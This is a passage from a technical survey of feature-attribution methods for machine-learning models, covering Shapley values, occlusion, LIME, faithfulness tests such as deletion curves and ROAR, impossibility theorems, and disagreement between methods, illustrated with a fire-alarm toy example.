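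The two sides largely answer different questions. An engineer who wants to know which columns the program uses, or what would happen if an applicant lied on the form, needs the interventional values. The conditional values are better for finding out what a column reveals about the score. If a model uses postcodes and not ethnicity, but the two are correlated, conditional values can give ethnicity a contribution. That contribution would misdescribe the program, but an auditor looking for indirect discrimination might want to see it. A lender that uses Shapley values to choose the reasons in a refusal letter has to decide which kind of value to use.

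The conditional approach is also harder to use in practice because it requires a model of how all the features depend on one another, and any errors in that model carry over into the map. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages but then assume independent features to make the calculation manageable, which turns it into the interventional version. Sarpong and Commey recommend using interventional values by default for tabular data and discussing conditional ones when two columns are meaningfully related.

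For images, the equivalent of the conditional approach is to fill in the hidden region with a generative model. This avoids black rectangles that were not in the classifier's training data, but it can make an important region look unimportant. If the model replaces a dog's head with another plausible dog's head, the classifier's score may hardly change.

### Patch size, superpixels and samples

The occlusion patch limits the detail of the map and can mix the contributions of neighbouring features. Suppose the patch covers three neighbouring readings of the alarm, and each reading is assigned the average drop in score over the patches that contain it. Covering sensors 1 to 3 lowers the score by 1, and covering sensors 2 and 3 with ventilation raises it by 0.5. Sensor 1 then gets 1, while sensors 2 and 3 get only 0.25 each because they are close enough to ventilation in the list to share a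 patch with it.

In *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the recordings contain 640 voltage samples over ten cycles, so an occlusion window of 60 samples covers almost a full cycle. The overlap between the map and the true disturbance, where 1 is a perfect match, was about 0.77 for swells but only 0.10 for brief impulses and 0.02 for notches. The paper attributes the low scores to a window that is wide relative to the events. The window's width can't be the whole explanation, because LIME used blocks of only 16 samples and scored 0.003 for impulses and 0.02 for notches. However, LIME estimated the effects of 40 blocks from just 128 altered copies, and the network may also have relied on something other than the disturbance.

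Superpixels have a similar effect on LIME. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, explained a classifier of scanned documents with several ways of dividing the page, and repeated each calculation with new random copies. They measured how well the rankings of the regions agreed between runs, with 1 for the same order every time:

| Regions | Agreement between runs | Variation explained by the formula |
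|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 39% |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 22% |
| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 56% |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 51% |
| Boxes around text plus a 4 × 4 grid | 0.84 | 33% |
| Boxes around text plus a 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 29% |

Finer grids made the rankings less stable, as expected when more coefficients must be estimated from random copies. A coarse grid gives more stable rankings but cannot separate two items in the same cell. When the regions followed the layout of the page, the maps showed that the classifier relied on printed identification codes, a known shortcut in this collection. Superpixel maps often obscured this reliance.

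More samples reduce the random error but don't make up for a poor choice of the other settings. If we fit the equally weighted formula for the alarm to more and more random patterns, a sensor's value settles at 1/4 even if the user wanted a different quantity. Telnoff and colleagues switched each region on or off with equal probability, so most copies of a page with 100 regions have between 40 and 60 blacked out. A formula fitted to such copies describes the classifier's behaviour on heavily damaged pages more than its behaviour near the original.

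The methods also differ greatly in computing cost:

| Method | Work for one map |
|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | one backward pass, after running the input and the reference |
| Integrated gradients | typically 20 to 300 gradients |
| Occlusion | one run per patch position, or 581 for a window of 60 moving over 640 samples |
| LIME | one run per altered copy, often thousands |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^d score calculations, or 16 for the alarm and about a million for 20 features |

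The time also depends on the model. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, but a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes. Computing Shapley values for images requires drastic shortcuts, because even a single random order takes 10,000 runs of the network for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, and using a population of references multiplies that number. For decision trees, however, an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the branching structure to compute exact Shapley values without going through every combination, which helps to explain why SHAP is so common for tabular data.

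### Contributions and causes

Even an exact contribution is easy to mistake for a cause. Sarpong and Commey collected misreadings from published work, such as the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's relevance. In the alarm example, sensor 1 has a Shapley value of 1/3, but lowering its reading from 1 to 0 does not change the score. The value averages over situations in which other sensors are absent, whereas at full smoke they are all present.

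A contribution also doesn't measure a feature's effect in the world. Ventilation contributes −1/2 to the alarm's score, but switching on a fan does not put out a fire and may feed it air. The contribution doesn't predict how the score would change if someone switched off the real fan, because the calculation keeps the smoke readings fixed. In a kitchen with light smoke, those readings would probably climb once the fan stopped. Predicting the result would require models of both the kitchen and the alarm.

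In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found a similar gap inside a language model. They decomposed the activity of one layer of GPT-2 Small into 32,768 patterns and trained small classifiers to predict from these patterns whether a film review was positive. For a classifier with one hidden layer, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input ranked the patterns in broadly similar ways, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed then strengthened 116 patterns one at a time inside the language model and measured the change in its preference between the words "wonderful" and "awful". The correlation between the size of a pattern's average relevance and the size of the change was at most 0.28, and the sign of the relevance did not reliably predict the direction of the change.

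The attribution methods may have described the small classifier correctly. But the classifier learned which patterns accompany positive reviews, and a pattern can accompany positive reviews without influencing the language model's next word. The methods' agreement is therefore no evidence that they found the causes of the language model's behaviour.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the relevance values separated the patterns that had changed from the others with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only word that carried sentiment, the score was 0.52. The choice of reference probably accounts for some of this difference. Most patterns are inactive in most sentences, so a pattern that becomes inactive moves closer to its usual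 value in the reference data, and its measured contribution is small even though it changed.

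## Testing whether a map is faithful to the model

A map is faithful if it agrees with what the model does, and plausible if it agrees with what a human expert would consider relevant. A heat map that covers a tumour is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the classifier relied on a mark in the corner of the scan. A map that highlights the mark would be faithful, though a radiologist would probably think it was wrong.

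Plausibility is fairly easy to measure. People outline the object in each picture, and a program computes how much of the map falls inside the outline. Sarpong and Commey point out that these scores are often treated as measures of faithfulness, although a map can match the outline perfectly while the model relies on something outside it. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) measured the two properties separately in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They trained some image classifiers in the usual way and others with methods that give images of the same class similar internal representations. The second kind of training tended to produce more faithful maps, but the comparison with human outlines was inconclusive.

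Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody knows the correct relevance values. Researchers instead change the input or the model and check whether the result fits the map.

### Removing features from the input

A deletion curve shows how the score changes as a program removes features in order of relevance, starting with the most relevant. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. One way to summarise a deletion curve is to average the drops in score over L steps:

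D = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ_k ( s(x) − s(x_k) )

Here k runs from 1 to L, and x_k is the input without its k most relevant features.

For the fire alarm at (1, 1, 1, 1), the Shapley map (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −1/2) ranks the smoke sensors above ventilation. Setting the readings to zero in that order gives scores of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0, so D is 0.3. If the software takes absolute values before ranking, ventilation comes first, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and D is −0.2. D depends only on the order of the features, so the absurd map (100, 2, 1, 0) also gets 0.3.

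Two related tests, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text in 2020, apply to a set S of features that an explanation names as important:

Sufficiency(S) = s(x) − s(x with only S)

Comprehensiveness(S) = s(x) − s(x without S)

Low sufficiency values are good, because they mean that the named features alone keep the score up. High comprehensiveness values are good, because they mean that the score falls without those features. With zeros for the missing readings, the alarm gives the following results at (1, 1, 1, 1):

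| Features named | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| x4 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| all four | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Naming only sensor 1 scores as well on sufficiency as naming all three sensors. Naming all three gets the best comprehensiveness value in the table, while naming only sensor 1 gets 0. Sensor 1 can satisfy someone who wants a short reason that was enough to sound the alarm, but finding out what the alarm depended on requires all three.

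The last row shows that naming every feature gets a worse sufficiency value than naming sensor 1 alone, even though it reproduces the score exactly. This happens because leaving out ventilation raises the score above its original level, and the formula counts any rise as a success.

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, also tests the size of the relevance values. It treats the map as a prediction of how the score will change and measures the squared error:

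Infidelity = E[ ( Σ_i R_i·I_i − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) )² ]

I is a random change that the test subtracts from the input, and E is the average over such changes. Suppose each change sets one randomly chosen alarm reading to zero. The single-feature occlusion map (0, 0, 0, −1/2) predicts all four results exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The Shapley map is off by 1/3 for each smoke sensor, so its infidelity is 1/12. If each change instead removes either all three smoke readings together or ventilation, with equal probability, the Shapley map has an infidelity of 0 and the occlusion map has an infidelity of 1/2.

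The verdict reverses because the choice of changes largely determines which map scores best. Sarpong and Commey give a formula for the map with the lowest possible infidelity under any suitable distribution of changes. When each change removes one reading, that map is the occlusion map. Choosing the distribution therefore means choosing a definition of relevance, and the test measures how close other methods come to it.

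### Removing features and retraining

Covering parts of a photograph with grey squares makes it unlike the training images, so the model's score may fall even if the squares cover nothing important. Hooker and colleagues proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to rule out this explanation. They computed maps for the training images, removed the pixels ranked most relevant in each and trained a new model on the altered images. If the removed pixels mattered, the new model's accuracy should fall further than if random pixels had been removed. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) recount in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings on this test.

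ROAR trains a new model on the altered images so that they are familiar to it, but this means it tests a different model from the one that produced the maps. If every fire in the alarm's log filled the room with smoke, a new alarm trained without sensor 1 would learn to use sensors 2 and 3 and would be just as accurate. This would show that fires can be detected without sensor 1, but not whether the original alarm used it.

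ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since every point on the curve requires a new round of training. A more basic problem is that it produces an accuracy for a whole data set, so it can rate an attribution method but not the map for an individual decision, as Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the model instead. A map that explains what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it has learned. Their test compares R_θ(x) with R_θ′(x), where R is the relevance attribution operator, θ is the trained weights, and θ′ is the same weights partly or fully randomised. In one version, they randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output and keeping earlier layers randomised, and computed a new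 map after each step. In another, they randomised a single layer at a time and left the others intact.

They measured the similarity between maps in several ways, including rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps order the pixels identically and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a method that multiplies it by Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any classifier.

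For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the relevance values changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, and the signed rank correlation fell to zero. But in the absolute values, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after several blocks of layers were randomised. Both methods give black pixels zero relevance under any weights if the reference is black, so a white digit on a black background keeps its outline in the map. Many displays use absolute values, so they hide the signs, which did respond to the model.

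In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit in the image as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning random diagnoses to CT scans. If a map stays the same after the network is trained on them, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

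Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test's result depends on the task. If an image contains only a digit, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may respond to the same pixels because the image contains nothing else. Similar maps from the two networks are then not evidence against the method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses.

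They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of random networks. It passed on these tasks, as did the plain gradient.

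This is a good reply to the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model, but a weaker defence of the method in ordinary use. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps mostly by eye and from a few examples, and many real images contain one centred object. If the trained and random networks produce the same map for such an image, a viewer cannot learn from it what training added, even if the map is correct for both networks.

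Yona and Greenfeld still accept the basic requirement that a method used to explain a model must depend on that model, but they doubt that it is strong enough to distinguish between existing methods. Passing the test shows little, because a map can pass without helping anyone notice a wrong decision. A failure is more informative, but it applies only to the network and the kind of images tested.

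### Four ways of hiding part of a breast scan

The outcome of a deletion test can depend on what replaces the deleted features, as Poolpol and colleagues show for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They used 1,022 scans of single breasts, each labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They trained a transformer on 792 of the scans, and it correctly classified 57% of the 116 test scans. That accuracy is poor for a medical classifier, but a map can still be faithful to what a weak model does.

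The study compared seven methods. Two use attention alone (last-layer attention and attention rollout), three combine attention with gradients (Grad-SAM, GMAR and gradient attention rollout), and the other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. Poolpol and colleagues computed deletion curves by hiding patches of the scan in steps of 5%. They tried replacing the patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, and also tried attention masking, which stops the network from using a patch. The table gives the area under the model's confidence curve for four orders of patch removal, and lower values are better.

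| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM beats a random order by only 0.008, which is within the margin of error. With attention masking, the gap is 0.176. Grad-CAM's own value barely changes between the two, so nearly all of the increase comes from a change in the random order's value.

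"Black" here meant a brightness ten standard deviations below the average, darker than anything in the test scans. Such patches probably ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. The values in that column are all close to one third, the average confidence of a three-class model that can no longer tell the classes apart. Once a few black patches have ruined the prediction, it hardly matters which patch is replaced next. Attention masking leaves the remaining patches unchanged and adds no abnormal brightness, so more unimportant patches can be removed before the prediction fails, and differences between good and bad maps become visible.

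Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four. Larger gaps between methods don't prove this, because a test can separate methods for the wrong reason, and a scan with missing patches may also be unfamiliar to the model. The case against black patches is much stronger, because they show how the classifier responds to a brightness that no scanner produced, which no radiologist wants to know.

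They also conclude that the ranking of the methods depends on the replacement. The evidence for this is thin for the two leading methods, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, which differ by at most 0.01 in every column. The choice of class had a clearer effect. Grad-CAM's deletion value under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475 when they averaged its maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Last-layer attention, which is the same for every class, scored 0.407. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from class-specific information.

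The maps' appearance did not reliably indicate these results. In a malignant example, all the class-specific methods marked the lesion, yet their average deletion values under attention masking ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had the same average value, but their maps of a scan without a lesion looked different.

### Why the tests disagree

Such conflicts could arise if the tests all measure a single quantity, faithfulness, with varying amounts of error. Tomsett and colleagues examined this possibility with methods from psychology, where several questionnaires about the same trait should give similar results. They applied four attribution methods to a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 86% accuracy, and used an edge detector for comparison.

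The agreement was poor. When they removed the most relevant pixels first, gradient times input scored best if the pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP scored best if they were replaced with random colours. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, which should keep the score high if the map is good, the ranking was roughly reversed. The edge detector was then among the best methods, although it does not use the network, because it gives low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those removes little information.

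The tests also ranked the methods inconsistently from one image to the next. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings for every image and 0 means random rankings, the highest score was 0.48, and researchers often treat scores below 0.65 as unreliable. A method's good average is therefore weak evidence that its map of a particular image is the most faithful one. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and present their results as a warning that such tests can fail.

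Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of this disagreement is not due to error. They construct a model with four features and compare three maps of it. One map scores best on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. The calculations are exact, so better measurement would not reduce the disagreement.

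They explain that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and accuracy requires a definite claim. A list of relevant features can mean that the decision depends on them or that they are enough to support it. Relevance values can be predictions of how the score will change, or just a ranking. A reader can't tell from the map which meaning is intended, so the demand for faithfulness is incomplete until somebody specifies the claim.

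Shanklin and colleagues show that eight published tests fit a common scheme with three parts: a set of altered inputs to compare with the original, a rule for what counts as a favourable response, and a way to combine the results. Comprehensiveness and the deletion curve, for example, use the same rule but different altered inputs. The scheme leaves out ROAR because ROAR changes the model. The researchers propose justifying each part by the purpose of the explanation, and try this on the notices that lenders send to rejected applicants.

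The alarm example supports their argument. Sensor 1 alone scores −0.5 for sufficiency and 0 for comprehensiveness, and both numbers are exact. People use "relevant" to mean either "necessary" or "sufficient", and one would have to rule out one of these meanings to call one score the true measure of faithfulness and the other a noisy copy. One could also hold the stricter view that an explanation is faithful only if the model actually computes its output in the way the explanation describes. Tests that alter only the input could not establish that.

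But incomplete specification can't explain everything. Tomsett and colleagues found correlations of only 0.58 to 0.77 between average-colour and random-colour versions of the same deletion test, and few users have a reason to care about one colour more than the other. The black patches in the breast scans are best regarded as an error, because the test was meant to measure the effect of missing information and mostly measured the effect of unrealistic input. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement is part of the claim or a source of error. It can be part of the claim, as when a scan is compared with a healthy one, but comparing a scan with an impossible one is usually an error.

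Their view also carries a practical risk, because if every test is legitimate for some purpose, a developer can run several and report only the one that makes the product look best. Stating what the map is claimed to show before testing it would prevent this and tell readers how to interpret the map.

### Training models on masked inputs

Training the model from the start on inputs with missing parts takes less compute than retraining it after every removal, and it also ensures that the test inputs resemble the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the relevance values predict the effect of a change within a stated tolerance (agreement) and that the model's training covered changes of that kind (validity).

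Ordinary language models fail the validity condition for missing words. They are trained to predict the next token from complete text, so a zero embedding or a padding token in the middle of a sentence is unlike their training data. The resulting change in the score partly reflects the model's response to unfamiliar input.

Madsen and colleagues trained their model, Steerling-8B, to recover tokens that had been randomly replaced with a special mask token. The proportion of masked tokens varied from none to all. The model thus learns to treat the mask token as "no information at this position", so masking a word to delete it in a test resembles what the model saw throughout training. Madsen and colleagues credit earlier work with using the same idea in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. Fine-tuning makes the remedy available for already trained models,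 but the test then applies to the fine-tuned model, which may rely on different words than the original did.

Steerling-8B computes its maps using integrated gradients, with the mask token as the reference. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real word are states that the model was trained on, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path that way. The masking procedure they describe never produces the points in between, which are blends of two embeddings. Replacing a word with the mask and recording the change in score would avoid this problem, but would require one run of the model per word.

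Masked training also does not remove the disagreement between the tests. Suppose we retrain the fire alarm on records with randomly masked readings, in a building where smoke always reaches all three sensors. The new alarm would learn to infer a masked reading from the other two. Masking sensor 1 would still leave the score about the same, even though the training records included such masking, while masking all three sensors would lower it.

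## What a single map leaves undetermined

Even a map calculated without error reduces a complicated function to one number per feature, so very different models can have the same map. This is a problem when people use the map to predict how the model would respond to a slightly different input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise the score, and a radiologist may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the model's output.

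### Behaviour near the input

One model has a single feature x and the score g(x) = x. A second model uses the same feature, but its score h(x) rises as 2x until x reaches 0.75 and then falls at the same rate. Both scores go from 0 at a reference of x = 0 to 1 at an input of x = 1, so completeness requires x to have a relevance of 1 in both models. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises g and lowers h.

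The reverse can also happen. A third score, k(x), equals x when x is above 0.5, but as x rises from 0 to 0.5, it falls steeply from 5. Near the input, k behaves exactly like g, yet its relevance is −4.

| Score | At the reference, 0 | At the input, 1 | Relevance | At 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| h | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| k | 5 | 1 | −4 | 1.1 |

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this observation into a theorem about every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. They treat the user as someone conducting a statistical test. The model behaves in one of two ways near the input, such as rising or falling with a certain feature, and the user has a rule for deciding between them from the map alone. Let p be the probability that the rule recognises a rising model, taking the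 rising model on which it does worst, and let q be the same probability for falling models. The theorem says that

p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rising" achieves 1 + 0.

To prove this, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any relevance value, some model has both. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore share a map, as g and h do. If the rule outputs "rising" with probability r given that map, it is right about the rising model with probability r and about the falling model with probability 1 − r. These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule's worst-case probabilities of being right about rising and falling models add up to at most 1.

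The theorem requires that the feature can take a continuous range of values, with at least some of the reference values outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine the behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem does not apply, and the relevance values show how the score responds to each feature.

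Because training may rarely produce the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages over simple curves of the form a·xⁿ − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. If n is 2, the input is 1 and the references are −0.8 and 0.8 in equal numbers, the relevance is 0.36a − 1 and the slope at the input is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a lies between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens in about 31% of cases. The paper gives a general lower bound of 25%, but its stated condition on the references is too weak, because a single reference at 0.8 satisfies it and the signs then differ in only about 2% of cases.

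The experiments are better evidence about trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. One task was to predict from the map whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and the other was to predict whether the output varied unusually strongly with the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image results are less worrying for ordinary use, because the researchers tested single pixels, while people usually read a saliency map by region.

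Some narrower questions still have reliable answers. The gradient at x = 1 distinguishes g from h, since it is 1 for g and −2 for h. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is always reliable for small enough changes to the input, but how small depends on the model. At x = 0.74, the gradient of h is 2, yet the score starts to fall once x has risen by 0.01. A complete map is designed to account for the difference in score between the input and the reference, and it does so correctly for both g and h, where that difference is 1.

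For other questions, one can run the model on the altered input. One run is enough to find out what happens at x = 1.1. Checking a whole range takes more runs, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that trying random points works if there is a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose that the score cannot change faster than the features do, and that an engineer wants to detect an effect of at least 0.01 when features change by up to 0.05. For one feature, a dozen runs or fewer give a 90% chance of finding it. For ten pixels of a watermark that may change together, the same chance requires about 20,000 runs. That takes a lot of computation but is feasible, whereas a whole photograph would require far too many runs to be feasible.

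The theorem applies to integrated gradients and Shapley values because both satisfy completeness and linearity. Some later accounts overstate the theorem. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) states that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

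### Advice that does not jump

Someone who wants a different decision may use a map as advice, raising the features with positive relevance and lowering those with negative relevance. Recourse is a change that a person can make to get a better outcome. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, require only that the map point towards some input within the person's reach that improves the outcome enough. They also require robustness, meaning that the map should not jump when the input changes slightly. They prove that, for any nontrivial goal that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method meets both requirements.

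Even the simple score x² causes the conflict. Suppose a person wants to raise it by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. The person has to move left from −1 and right from 1, while either direction works between −0.75 and 0.75. The relevance must therefore change from negative to positive somewhere in this range. If it changes continuously, it is 0 at some point, where it gives no direction even though both would work. SmoothGrad has this problem at x = 0, because its relevance for this score is always 2x.

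Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a program that accepts a portrait photograph only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. Its score is the square of the difference. If the two are equally bright, making the background either darker or lighter would help, but the gradient is zero everywhere. For one rejected photograph, the gradient methods and standard LIME returned blank maps. SHAP gave every pixel the same slightly negative value, which was equally useless because darkening the whole picture does not change the contrast.

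One remedy is to list several options, such as "darken the background or lighten it", instead of returning a single map. Another is to point towards the nearest acceptable input, which works when the region of acceptable inputs is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two acceptable inputs stays inside the region. The nearest acceptable input then changes smoothly with the starting point, so the direction towards it is both useful and robust. The fire alarm meets this condition because it sounds whenever x1 + x2 + x3 − 0.5·x4 exceeds 0.4, so a single flat boundary separates the two decisions, but few neural networks are this simple.

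When the two requirements conflict, Fokkema and colleagues give priority to useful advice. That seems right, since two applicants with nearly identical records may have different easiest ways to get a loan. So a jump in the map is not necessarily a fault in the method, and an engineer who smooths it away may remove correct information about the model.

### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with attribution methods. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the results disagree. Most did not mind differing relevance values, because they knew the methods use different scales. They objected when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One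 interviewee described a refused loan for which bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on two tables of data, as well as a collection of news articles and a collection of photographs. One of the tables described criminal defendants using seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two measure contribution, which probably explains much of this disagreement.

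Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest in news articles, and most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of them in the same position. For photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used the same superpixels, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 across individual pixels. LIME and this version of SHAP can be expected to agree because both fit a linear formula to altered copies of the image, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

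*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, points out that even a single method, occlusion, produces different maps when its settings change. Sarpong and Commey note that one can also alter a map almost arbitrarily while barely changing the prediction.

Practitioners have no settled way of dealing with these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of disagreeing explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the explanations agree more. This might be useful if it produces simpler models, since many methods agree on linear ones. However, the training changes the model being explained, and agreement would then no longer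 count as independent support for a map.

### When another model would have done as well

Training usually involves random choices, so a second run can produce an equally accurate model with different maps. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if two features are collinear (strongly correlated) and training can produce models that rank them in opposite orders. A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance, stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it has no ties. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to relevance values adding up to a score.

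The proof takes four lines. Suppose smoke always reaches the fire alarm's sensors equally, and one training run produces an alarm that relies more on sensor 1 while another produces an alarm that relies more on sensor 2. A complete ranking has to put one sensor first. A stable ranking has to put the same sensor first for both alarms, so it is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof.

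The premise that training produces both orders matters more than the short proof. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds whenever training treats the two features alike, and they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Rankings do not always become less stable as correlation increases. In a lending example, the main reason for a refusal changed between models in 20% of cases when the correlation between two features was 0.3, in none when it was 0.5 to 0.7, and in 28% when it was 0.9. A clearly more important feature can consistently rank above the other even when the two are correlated.

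The theorem concerns importance averaged over many inputs. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single inputs are at least as unstable on average. This is correct for the size of the fluctuations, because the variance of an average cannot exceed the average variance. But whether two features swap ranks also depends on the gap in their importance, which can be much wider for one applicant than for the whole population.

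To describe its deployed model, a bank needs only that model's map. Stability across other models matters when people treat the map as a finding about the world, or when a customer asks why they were refused. A letter that cites income may describe the bank's model correctly, but a different random seed might have produced an equally good model that based the refusal on debt.

Different kinds of models can also make the same decisions but have different feature rankings. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP rankings of models with identical predictions across 24 datasets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. Rankings tended to be similar for models of the same kind, but often differed between tree-based and linear models.

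Part of the reason is that the predictions in this comparison were yes-or-no decisions, while SHAP explains scores. The alarm and its uncapped version make the same decision at every input. Their Shapley values at (1, 1, 1, 1), with a reference of zeros, are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −1/2) for the alarm and (1, 1, 1, −1/2) for the uncapped version. Ranked by size, ventilation comes first for the alarm and last for the uncapped version. Both maps are correct, so knowing that the alarm sounded, or even knowing every input at which it would sound, is not enough to determine the map.

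### The explanation distribution

*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses a probability distribution over the weights θ instead of a single trained model. Each draw of θ produces its own map R_θ(x) for the same input x, and the paper calls the resulting distribution of maps the explanation distribution. The probability that a map has a certain property is the probability of drawing weights that produce such a map.

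The weights can come from several methods. A deep ensemble consists of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and randomly switches off some of its units each time it runs. A Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network, but draws new weights from a bell-shaped distribution around the trained ones. LIME makes random choices of its own, so its maps vary both because the models differ and because runs of LIME differ. The paper's experiments run LIME once for each set of weights, so they cannot separate these two sources of variation.

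A user can't inspect every map, so the paper condenses the distribution into summaries. Suppose an engineer trains five fire alarms in a building where smoke always reaches all sensors equally. Three compute x1 − 0.5·x4 and two compute x2 − 0.5·x4. With a reference input of all zeros, the maps at (1, 1, 1, 1) are (1, 0, 0, −0.5) for the first three and (0, 1, 0, −0.5) for the other two.

| Summary | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Ventilation |
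|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
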